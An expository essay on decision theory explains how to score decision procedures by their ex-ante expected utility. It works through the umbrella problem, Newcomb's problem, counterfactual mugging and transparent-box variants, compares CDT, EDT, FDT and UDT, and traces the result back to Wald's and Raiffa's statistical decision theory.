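# Scoring decision procedures by ex-ante expected utility

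## Decision problems, acts and procedures

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what the outcome will be. An agent is anything with options, beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Much of the field concerns which option is best in a single choice, given what the agent knows at the time. One can also evaluate the procedure an agent uses to make its choices, by how well the agent would do on average across everything that might happen to it. This average is called ex-ante expected utility ("ex ante" is Latin for "from before").

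### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. It covers everything the agent cares about, so the pleasure of an evening off and the misery of a failed exam go on the same scale. In puzzles about money, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the common simplification that one dollar equals one unit of utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an option's expected utility as a "probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities". You compute it by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the products. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has a dull evening, and she values passing at 1 and failing at −8. If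 she doesn't, she has a fun evening, and she values passing at 5 and failing at −2. Her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

So she should study, even though the fun evening is better whether she passes or fails. That doesn't justify choosing the fun evening, because her choice changes how likely she is to pass. Much of the difficulty in decision theory comes from cases where it is less obvious what a choice changes.

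### A decision about an umbrella

The next problem includes an observation. Someone about to leave home can take an umbrella or leave it. The probability of rain is 0.3. Before she goes, she hears a forecast that is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. Carrying the umbrella keeps her dry but lowers her utility by 2 units whatever the weather. Getting wet lowers it by 10.

That paragraph is a *problem setup*, a full description of a decision problem: its chance variables and their probabilities, what the agent may observe, the available acts, and the payoffs. A *chance variable* is a fact that the agent's choice does not affect and whose probability the setup gives. The two here are the weather and whether the forecast is right. The student's exam result would not qualify, because studying changes its probability.

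An *information state* is what the agent knows when she must act. The umbrella problem has two, "the forecast was rain" and "the forecast was dry". Most mornings with a dry forecast stay dry and some turn wet, but she cannot tell them apart at the door, so they share one information state. An *act* is one choice made in one information state, such as leaving the umbrella at home after a dry forecast.

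A *decision procedure* is the rule or process by which the agent arrives at its acts. Its *output* is what it returns in a given information state. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes a minimal case, in which a program with source code S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. Here S is the procedure, X is the information state and Y is the output.

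The complete table of a procedure's outputs, one for each information state, is its *policy*. A policy is less than a procedure. One person may work out the expected utilities every morning, while her neighbour follows a rule he learned from his mother, and if both end up carrying umbrellas on exactly the mornings with a rain forecast, they have two procedures and one policy. With two information states and two acts there are four policies:

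| Policy | After a rain forecast | After a dry forecast | Ex-ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only if the forecast is rain | take | leave | −1.36 |
| Always an umbrella | take | take | −2 |
| Never an umbrella | leave | leave | −3 |
| Umbrella only if the forecast is dry | leave | take | −3.64 |

The last column is the *score*, the average utility of following the policy, taken over all the chance variables before the agent has observed any of them. Rain follows a rain forecast with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and a dry forecast with probability 0.06. Dry weather follows a dry forecast with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and a rain forecast with probability 0.14. Someone with the first policy carries the umbrella whenever the forecast is rain, which is on 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 of mornings, and gets wet on the 0.06 of mornings when it rains after a dry forecast. Her score is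 0.38 × (−2) + 0.06 × (−10) = −1.36. Someone who does the reverse carries the umbrella on 0.62 of mornings and gets wet on 0.24, so her score is −3.64. She would do better to ignore the forecast.

Carrying the umbrella on exactly the mornings when it rains would be better still, with an average of −0.6. But that is not a policy in this problem, because a policy assigns outputs to information states, and no information state here includes the weather.

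A policy can also output a probability for each act. Suppose she always takes the umbrella after a rain forecast and tosses a fair coin to decide after a dry one. This policy scores −1.68, halfway between the first two rows of the table. Randomising doesn't help her here, but the definition of a policy must allow it.

### Three times at which to evaluate a choice

The score is calculated from the standpoint before the forecast. What the agent does could also be evaluated at two other times, and the verdicts can differ.

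Suppose the forecast is dry one morning, she leaves the umbrella at home, and it pours. Ex ante, before any observation, we evaluate the whole policy, and hers has the best score of the four. After the observation but before the outcome, we evaluate the act, given what she knows at the door. The chance of rain after a dry forecast is 0.06 ÷ 0.62, a little under 10%, so leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of about −0.97, against −2 for taking it. An act's expected utility given what the agent knows when it acts is its *conditional expected utility*. By that measure she was right to leave the umbrella. Ex post, after the outcome, her utility is −10, and taking the umbrella would have given her −2.

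Hardly anyone would call her irrational for this, and decision theorists mostly set the ex-post verdict aside when they ask what it was rational to do. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes what an agent ought to do in light of all the facts from what it ought to do in light of its beliefs. In its example, a rescuer must decide which of two mine shafts to block, if either, without knowing where the miners are. The best choice in light of all the facts is to block the shaft with the miners in it, but given what the rescuer knows, it is arguably best to block neither.

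The other two evaluations are harder to choose between. They agree in the umbrella case. The policy with the best score also picks the better act after each forecast, because what she does about the umbrella has no bearing on the weather or the forecast. The two evaluations can disagree when someone has predicted what the agent will do.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside.

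The contents of the opaque box depend on a *predictor*, a party that forecasts the agent's output and sets the payoffs accordingly. Some time before the choice, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has a very good record (99% correct in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use), and the agent knows all of this. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does will move money into or out of the box.

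| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the lower figure is $1,000 more than the upper one. But because the predictor is reliable, agents nearly always end up in the top left or bottom right cell. People new to the problem tend to find one of these observations decisive and the other irrelevant, but they disagree about which. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports that philosophers are still nowhere near a consensus after more than fifty years.

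### Four decision theories

Four theories matter for what follows. The first two are the established rivals in academic philosophy; the other two are newer.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. Taking the second box adds $1,000 and cannot affect what the predictor has already done, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given the evidence that choosing the act provides. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is in the box, so EDT recommends it.

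Yudkowsky and Soares's **functional decision theory (FDT)** recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of one's decision function wherever anyone computes or predicts that function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast is one of those places. An FDT agent therefore expects the opaque box to be probably full if it takes only that box and probably empty if it takes both, so it takes only the opaque box.

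**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** grew out of Dai's 2009 post. It recommends following the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and not re-ranking policies after observations. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work began, gives UDT's formula as EDT's with the observation removed. The agent in Newcomb's problem sees nothing that hints at the prediction, so UDT also recommends one-boxing.

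The last three agree on this problem but differ in other setups. They also differ on what the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares phrase CDT's question as "Which physical act of mine causes the best outcome?" For FDT, they replace the physical act with an output of the decision procedure.

UDT goes a step further and selects the whole table of outputs. In Dai's first version, according to LessWrong, the agent looked for the best output for the one input it had received. Dai found that such an agent could fail to coordinate with itself across different inputs, so he changed the theory to have the agent pick an entire policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the corrected version as an algorithm that computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best one, and, when an input arrives, returns the output that mapping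 assigns to it. In the umbrella problem, the agent fills in the table of four policies before the forecast and then acts on its top row.

Newcomb's problem has only one information state, so its table of outputs has a single row. "Take one box" can name either an act or a policy, and it is easy to confuse praise for one with praise for the other. Some defenders of CDT keep the two apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may accept that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, since the disposition will prompt the predictor to fill the box, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares see little sense in calling a way of reasoning good and the resulting act a mistake if agents who reason that way reliably get more of what they want.

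Both sides can agree on every payoff and on how often the predictor is right. They disagree about whether to grade the act or the procedure that produced it.

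## How the score is calculated

To score a policy, you work out what the agent would end up with in every situation the chance variables allow, weight each result by the probability of that situation, and add up:

score(policy) = Σ_c P(c) × u(c, policy)

Here c assigns a value to every chance variable, P(c) is the probability of that combination of values, and u(c, policy) is the agent's utility under c if it follows that policy. The sum runs over every possible c.

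In the umbrella problem, the day can be wet or dry and the forecast can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. Each score in the problem's table is a sum over those four.

### The steps in order

The arithmetic is rarely the hard part. The term u(c, policy) needs more care, because the agent's policy can affect the payoff at more places than the one where the agent acts. It helps to work in a fixed order:

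1. List the chance variables and the probability of each combination of their values.
2. List the information states in which the agent must act, and the acts available in each. This fixes which policies there are.
3. Mark every place where the setup uses the procedure's output. The agent's own act is one such place, and a predictor's forecast is another.
4. Choose one policy and insert it at all of those places.
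5. Compute the payoff for each combination of chance values.
6. Multiply each payoff by the probability of its combination, and add up the products.

You compare policies by repeating steps 4 to 6 for each one. If a policy outputs probabilities instead of a definite act, the payoff in step 5 is the average payoff of the possible acts, weighted by those probabilities.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a formal version of steps 3 and 4. Its definition of a decision problem includes a list of "dependants", which are parts of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A *dependence function* takes the agent's policy and returns a policy for each dependant. Chance then picks a starting state, and the dependant assigned to that state draws an action from its policy. The action leads, perhaps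 with some further chance, to a new state, and the process repeats until it reaches a final state with a utility attached. The definition requires that this happen with probability 1, since a run that never ended would have no utility to include in the average.

The definition treats the agent as one dependant among others. In Newcomb's problem, the person standing in front of the boxes is a dependant whose dependence function returns the agent's policy unchanged. The predictor is another dependant, whose function may distort the policy a little. Treating both as dependants makes it hard to change the policy where the agent acts but forget to change it where someone predicts the agent, which is the mistake step 4 guards against.

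### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

Suppose the predictor errs with probability 0.01, whatever the agent chooses. The error is the only chance variable. The agent has one information state and two available acts, so there are two deterministic policies. The setup uses the procedure's output twice, in the predictor's forecast and in the agent's choice of boxes.

With "one-box" inserted at both places, a correct predictor has filled the opaque box, so the agent gets $1,000,000, and a mistaken one has left it empty, so the agent gets nothing. With "two-box" inserted at both places, a correct predictor has left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, and a mistaken one has filled it, so the agent gets $1,001,000.

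| Policy | Predictor correct (0.99) | Predictor errs (0.01) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

These are the same four payoffs as in the usual table for Newcomb's problem, but the columns are different. When the columns are the two possible forecasts, two-boxing is $1,000 better in each. When they are "correct" and "errs", neither policy is better in both. The forecast can't head the columns here because its probability depends on which policy you have inserted, so it isn't a chance variable. (That the forecast may be treated as following the output at all is an assumption, and defenders of CDT dispute it.)

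How good does the predictor have to be? Write *a* for its accuracy. One-boxing scores 1,000,000*a*. Two-boxing scores 1,000*a* + 1,001,000(1 − *a*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*. The two are equal when

2,000,000*a* = 1,001,000, so *a* = 0.5005.

One-boxing has the higher score whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is far less accurate than people often imagine Newcomb's predictor to be. With the 75% accurate predictor that Cooper and colleagues use, one-boxing scores $750,000 and two-boxing scores $251,000.

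The break-even accuracy is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, put $1 in the first box and $10 or nothing in the second, which raises the break-even accuracy to 55%. With a predictor that is right 80% of the time, they calculate an expected value of $8 for one-boxing and $3 for two-boxing. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, says that any predictor better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem. That is right if one may choose the prizes. A predictor with an accuracy of 50.03% falls short with the standard amounts, but is more than accurate enough if the large prize is a billion dollars and each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

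This calculation assumes that the predictor forecasts both policies equally well. If it doesn't, the setup must specify both the probability that the opaque box is full for a one-boxer and the probability that it is full for a two-boxer. One-boxing then scores higher if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. You can't work out that difference from the predictor's overall accuracy alone. For example, a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing is right 99% of the time if it meets 99 one-boxers for every two-boxer. But the opaque box is full whatever the agent's policy is, so two-boxing scores $1,000 more.

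The best policy can also be randomised. Cooper and colleagues describe Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora must answer twice, with her memory of the first time erased by a drug before the second, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's utility is 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. The twins reason similarly but not identically. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

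Inserting *p* for Dorothea and F(*p*) twice for Theodora gives a score of 3F(*p*)² + 2(1 − *p*). Always cooperating and never cooperating score the same, about 2.08. Cooperating 88% of the time scores about 2.19, close to the best possible. F is almost flat near *p* = 1, so Dorothea can defect occasionally with little effect on what Theodora does.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent, unlike in Newcomb's problem, learns something important before it chooses. Omega, a predictor that is always right and that you know to be honest, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you knew nothing of the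 game until the coin had landed, so you could not have committed to paying in advance.

The coin is the only chance variable, because Omega never errs. You act in only one information state, "the coin fell tails and Omega is asking for $100", and in it you can pay or refuse. The setup uses your output in that state both on tails, when you respond to the request, and on heads, when you don't act but Omega consults its prediction of what you would have done on tails.

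| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying scores much higher than refusing. Fixing the coin at tails removes the heads column from the calculation, so paying gives −$100 and refusing gives $0.

The two calculations use the same payoffs, policies and accuracy for Omega, and differ only in how they weight the columns. The score uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5 because it lets the coin vary, while the second calculation uses 0 and 1 because it holds the coin's result fixed. The coin doesn't have to be fair for paying to score higher. If heads has probability *h*, paying scores 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), which is positive whenever *h* is above 1/101. Paying would still be narrowly ahead with a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred.

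Nesov adds that the coin may be deterministic, so that it could only have landed tails. The score stays the same because the 0.5 is based on what could be known before the toss, and a deterministic coin can be as unpredictable as any other. Whether someone who has already seen tails has any reason to pay is a separate question, which Nesov left to his readers.

A policy's score depends on the setup, so "pay Omega" has no score on its own. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated this with a second being, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. When you open a box, No-mega comes out with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays its usual game. The setup now uses your output in three places: your answer to Omega on tails, Omega's prediction on heads, and No-mega's prediction. Paying scores 4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing scores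 10,000*p*, so refusing scores higher when *p* is above about 0.33.

In both of these setups, we are told the probabilities. MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asked what to do when we aren't. Omega looks at a marble in an urn. If the marble is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided you would have paid had it been blue. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000. Your estimate of the marble's color has risen and fallen over years of gathering evidence, and you now learn that there has been a prediction market on the same question. Because the stakes are equal, paying has a positive score only if the probability of red is above one half. The answer therefore depends on which of your estimates you use for P(c), which the formula takes as an input and does not determine.

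### Conditioning before summing

The sum with the coin fixed at tails gives the conditional expected utility of paying, for an agent that knows how the coin fell. It is easy to mistake this for the score, because writers usually tell these stories from the point of view of someone who has already observed something. Nesov's story, for example, opens with the coin on tails. Readers naturally exclude whatever they know didn't happen and then start calculating.

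Di Lavore and colleagues propose a notation that makes this mistake easy to see. They write a decision problem as a short program with one line per event. Some lines draw a random value, such as the result of a coin toss. An "observe" line deletes every outcome that conflicts with a stated fact. If the program for counterfactual mugging included a line observing tails, that line would delete the heads outcome and its $10,000 payoff, and the program would return −$100 for paying. Without that line, the program would return the average over both outcomes, $4,950.

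Their treatment of Newcomb's problem does contain observe lines, but it still gives the correct scores of $8 and $3. They draw the forecast and the choice independently at random, use an observe line to make the two agree four times out of five, and then condition on each choice in turn. Conditioning on the choice is harmless here because there is only one information state, so fixing the choice amounts to picking a policy. Conditioning on the coin in Nesov's problem is different because the coin is a chance variable, and the score is supposed to average over it.

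An agent can also condition on an observation and still include the ruled-out branches in the average. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework for learning agents that can't assign a probability to everything they are unsure of. When an observation rules out a branch of events, the update step calculates that branch's expected return and adds it as a constant to the value of the remaining branch.

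Applied to Nesov's coin after tails, that step would give paying a value of 0.5 × (−100) plus a retained 0.5 × 10,000, which is again 4,950, and refusing a value of 0. Ordinary conditioning discards the retained part and scales the remaining probability back up to 1. The step resembles the score, but the agents in the paper rank policies by their worst case, whereas the score uses the average. The full update rule also ends with a rescaling, which makes it equivalent to ordinary conditioning for an agent with a single ordinary probability distribution.

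### Forgetting that a policy can respond to information

The rule against conditioning on what the agent has observed can sound as though it requires the agent to ignore those observations when acting. MacAskill's critique makes a similar objection. He had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares were unclear about the sense in which FDT agents get more utility than others. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, answered that he had in mind expected utility calculated from the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill replied with an example about lunch.

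Suppose you are choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Your prior was that you prefer avocado, but you have since tasted both, and the evidence is that you prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility by your prior, yet you should obviously choose the hummus. If he is right, scoring by the prior favors ignoring what you have since learned, and hardly anyone would want such a criterion.

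Demski replied that the best policy according to the prior is "taking whatever you like". Liking hummus and liking avocado are separate information states, and a policy assigns an output to each. For example, suppose the prior probability that you prefer avocado is 0.7, the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0, and you learn for certain which one you prefer by tasting both.

| Policy | You prefer avocado (0.7) | You prefer hummus (0.3) | Score |
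|---|---|---|---|
| Always avocado | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Always hummus | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whichever you prefer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whichever you don't prefer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MacAskill compares the top two rows, where avocado does score higher. But both of those policies have her order the same sandwich whatever she learns from tasting. When the table also includes policies that use what she learns, the highest-scoring one has her eat hummus if she finds that she prefers it. The weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. What she has learned determines which of the policy's outputs she acts on.

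Demski seems clearly right about this. The sandwich example fails as an objection to the score because it treats the output as a single act that has to serve for every information state. MacAskill had some excuse for reading the criterion as he did, since, as he points out, Yudkowsky and Soares don't state it in their paper. Demski says they left it out because the paper concentrated on harder cases, in which the agent is unsure about facts of logic and it is unclear what "expected utility by the prior" means.

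Counterfactual mugging fits the same pattern. A policy of paying is a response to the news that the coin landed tails, and the agent could respond quite differently to other news. The policy doesn't involve pretending that the coin might have landed heads.

Demski also grants that choosing the best policy and updating on what you have learned lead to the same choice of lunch, but not to the same choice in every problem. They can differ when your payoff depends on a prediction of what you would have done if you had learned something else. The price of a hummus sandwich doesn't depend on what you would have ordered if you had turned out to like avocado, but when Omega's coin lands heads, your payoff depends on what Omega predicts you would have done if it had landed tails.

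## Why a procedure's score can disagree with the scores of its acts

You can solve the sandwich problem one information state at a time. The best lunch for someone who turns out to like hummus and the best lunch for someone who turns out to like avocado together make up the best policy. The same method fails in counterfactual mugging, where it leads to refusing, the policy with the lower score. A short proof shows what conditions a problem must meet for the method to work.

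### When the best acts make up the best policy

Suppose the agent acts exactly once, whatever happens. The score is a sum over combinations of chance values, and you can group its terms by the information state in which each combination puts the agent:

score(policy) = Σ_s P(s) × V(s, a_s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the agent ends up in state s, a_s is the act the policy assigns to s, and V(s, a_s) is the conditional expected utility of that act. For the best umbrella policy, the sum is 0.38 × (−2) for a rain forecast plus 0.62 × (−0.97) for a dry one, which again comes to about −1.36.

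Now assume three things about the setup:

- The probability of each state is the same whatever the procedure's outputs are.
- The conditional expected utility of an act in one state does not depend on the procedure's outputs in other states.
- The output in a state has only one use, which is to determine what the agent does there.

Under these assumptions, a policy that assigns the best act to every state has the highest possible score. If a policy assigns an inferior act to some state s, replacing that act with one whose conditional expected utility is higher by d raises the score by P(s) × d, because P(s) and the other terms stay the same. After all such replacements, each term is as large as it can be, and so is the sum.

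The same step shows that a policy can't be the best if it picks an inferior act in any state of positive probability. Acts in states with probability zero don't affect the score, so two policies can tie even if one of them picks a foolish act in such a state.

Randomising can't raise the score either. Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write expected utility as the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the probability that the agent chooses each act. An average is never larger than its largest member, so a deterministic policy can always do at least as well.

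### The same result in statistics

Statisticians had this result well before anyone published Newcomb's problem. In their typical problem, an agent sees a sample, such as the number of faulty items among ten taken from a shipment, and must then accept or reject the shipment without knowing how many of the other items are faulty. Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory in the 1940s, evaluated *decision functions*, which are policies that assign an act to every possible sample.

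Statisticians usually count losses instead of utilities. A decision function's Bayes risk is its average loss over both the unknown quantity and the sample, which is the score with the sign reversed. In stats-map's online notes, *Bayesian decision theory*, the agreement result is that taking the act with the lowest expected loss after each observation gives the decision function with the lowest Bayes risk. The notes trace this result to Wald and David Blackwell, among others. The University at Buffalo's lecture slides, *Bayesian Decision Theory*, cover the simplest case, in which the agent sorts things into two classes and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The overall error rate is an average of the error rates at each observation, so it is lowest when each of those is as low as possible.

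Wald didn't recommend choosing acts this way. After he died, Columbia University hired the mathematician Howard Raiffa to teach his theory. In an interview published as *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), Raiffa recalled that Wald's book was full of decision functions that minimise Bayes risk for some prior. But Wald used them to work out which decision functions were worth considering, and never chose one based on anyone's personal probabilities.

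Raiffa came to think that one should choose that way. In 1961 he and Robert Schlaifer published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, whose first chapter describes two basic modes of analysis. In a *normal-form* analysis, you list every decision function and compare their averages before seeing the sample. In an *extensive-form* analysis, you find the best act after each possible sample and work backwards from there.

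The agreement result guarantees that the two analyses recommend the same acts, and the extensive-form analysis can take far less work. An inspector who tests ten items may find anywhere from zero to ten faulty ones, so there are eleven possible counts. With two acts, accepting and rejecting, there are 2,048 decision functions to compare, but an extensive-form analysis needs only eleven comparisons, one for each count.

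Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, describes the decision tree he used to draw for his students. The agent first chooses an experiment, such as how many items to test, and chance determines the sample. The agent then chooses an act, and chance reveals the true value of the unknown quantity. Although the choice of experiment affects which samples can turn up, you can apply the agreement result to each experiment separately and then choose the experiment with the best average.

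To work backwards through this tree, you need the probability of each sample and the probability of each true value given the sample. Both depend on a prior. Raiffa's colleagues at Columbia thought priors were too subjective for science, so they would use only the probability of a sample given an assumed true value. With those probabilities alone, you can calculate how a whole decision function would perform for each assumed true value, but not which act is best after the sample you actually got.

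Raiffa objects that this approach makes a statistician consider samples that could have occurred but didn't. In his interview with Fienberg, he gives the example of nine failures followed by a success. One statistician had planned to run ten trials, and another had planned to stop at the first success. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, this sequence has probability (1 − *p*)⁹*p* under both plans, so Raiffa holds that both statisticians should draw the same conclusion.

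A conventional significance test treats one success in ten trials differently depending on whether the plan was to run ten trials or to stop at the first success. If the hypothesis is that success and failure are equally likely, the chance of at most one success in ten trials is about 1.1%, while the chance of needing at least ten trials to get a success is about 0.2%.

Raiffa's objection is a good one in problems like these, because the number of faulty items in a shipment doesn't depend on what the inspector would have done with a different sample. But ignoring samples that didn't occur isn't safe if someone else has responded to what the agent would have done with them.

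### How the agreement breaks down

Each of the three assumptions can fail.

A procedure's output can change the payoff in a branch of events that did not occur. In counterfactual mugging, your answer on tails also determines your payoff on heads, but the expected utility of paying, conditional on tails, excludes the heads payoff.

The output a procedure gives for a state can also change the chance that the agent reaches that state. Suppose criminals might lock a firm's files and demand a ransom, and will attack at most once. The firm would lose 10 units of utility by paying and 50 by refusing. The criminals have a fair idea of how each firm would respond, so they attack 30% of the firms that would pay and 2% of the firms that would refuse. For a firm under attack, paying is better by 40 units. But a policy of paying scores 0.3 × (−10) = −3, and a policy of refusing scores 0.02 × (−50) = −1.

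Finally, a setup can use the same output more than once. Evaluating a single act then usually means changing the output in one place and holding it fixed in the others, whereas changing the policy changes it everywhere. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever her twin Theodora does. If you hold Theodora's behaviour fixed, Dorothea should always defect, even though cooperating most of the time scores higher. The best policy here can involve randomising because Theodora's chance of cooperating depends on Dorothea's, so the policy's score is no longer a simple weighted average of the scores of Dorothea's two acts.

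In the original Newcomb's problem, too, both the predictor and the agent use the procedure's output. EDT's expected utility for one-boxing equals the score of a procedure that one-boxes, because EDT lets the forecast vary with the act. CDT holds the forecast fixed, so its evaluation differs from the score. The agent itself can also act several times in one information state, if it forgets in between.

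### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, an output changes the chance of reaching a state. The agent learns whether the million is there before deciding whether to take the extra thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described this variant in 1981, and Greene (2018) uses it in *Success-First Decision Theories* to test the standard theories.

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million. If it forecasts that she would take just that box, it puts the million in. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. There are two information states, "full" and "empty", and therefore four policies:

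| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Chance of a full box | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only that box | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take only that box | Take only that box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only that box | 0.01 | $10,010 |

The top score is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000. Always taking both boxes scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000.

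An agent who can see that the box holds the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only that one. CDT recommends taking both, as in the original problem. So does EDT, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents of a box she can see into. Followers of EDT do well in the original problem, but when the box is transparent they average $11,000, the same as followers of CDT. For this reason, Greene doesn't think their winnings in the original problem vindicate EDT. UDT recommends the policy in the top row, so an agent who follows it and sees a full box will take only that box and get $1,000 less than she could have.

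The conflict arises from the probabilities in the sum over information states. Changing the top policy's output on "full" to taking both boxes makes the full-box state worth $1,000 more but lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.01. At that probability, the extra $1,000 adds only $10 to the policy's score. The 0.98 fall in probability lowers the score by 0.98 × $999,000 = $979,020, because the agent usually gets $1,000 where she would have got $1,000,000. The net loss is $979,010, which is the whole difference between the two policies' scores. The conditional expected utilities at the full box include the $1,000 gain but not the change in probability.

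The predictor never considers the output on "empty", so the agreement result still applies to that output. Taking both boxes is the better act when the million is missing, and it also adds $10 to the score.

If 10,000 agents always take one box and 10,000 always take both, about 9,900 of the one-boxers and 100 of the two-boxers find a full box. Among the agents who find a full box, the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among those who find an empty box. Yet the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

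Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. One group can do better than another in every category and still do worse overall if the two groups are spread differently across the categories. Here the agents' own policies cause that difference in spread.

The top policy scores higher than always taking both boxes whenever the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time. A perfect predictor would make the conflict harder to state, because an agent who would take both boxes would never find a full box. With a 1% error rate, every kind of agent sometimes finds one, and the two-boxers who do are $1,000 richer than the one-boxers who do.

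### Experiments on acts and experiments on decision theories

Greene explains the conflict by comparing decision theory to drug research. A researcher varies one thing, the independent variable, and observes the effect on another, the dependent variable, while controlling for everything else. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment by deducing the results from the description of the problem. The dependent variable is how well the agent does, but the independent variable could be either her act or the decision theory she uses.

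He illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he predicted whether you would take it, and deposited a million dollars in your account if he predicted you would refuse. In the transparent version, he also tells you whether he made the deposit.

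An experiment on acts starts when you can take the bill. It holds fixed everything your act can't cause, including Friday's deposit. So if you take the bill, you end up with $1,000 more than you would have had by refusing it, whether or not the psychologist has told you about the deposit.

An experiment on decision theories starts when an agent can adopt one. Some agents get a theory that recommends refusing the bill, and others get one that recommends taking it. The psychologist then makes accurate predictions for both groups. Most agents in the first group end up with a million dollars, and most in the second end up with a thousand.

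Both results can be correct. Taking the bill on Monday makes you $1,000 richer, but having a theory that recommends taking it makes you much poorer, because of what the psychologist did on Friday. Greene concludes that the two sides disagree about which independent variable matters, and that describing their dispute as one about the definition of expected utility is a distraction. You could count only causal effects, as CDT does, and still favor one-boxing, because adopting a one-boxing theory before Friday causes the deposit.

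Greene also describes an experiment that fits EDT. It varies acts but leaves the prediction uncontrolled, so it measures how acts correlate with payoffs. The three experiments favor different choices:

| What the experiment varies | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, with the prediction held fixed | Take both | Take both |
| Acts, with the prediction left uncontrolled | Take one | Take both |
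| Decision theories | Take one | Take one on seeing a full box |

The score resembles Greene's experiment on decision theories, but Greene counts only what an agent causes by adopting a theory. To calculate the score, you insert the policy wherever the setup uses it, even if the agent could not have adopted it in time to cause anything.

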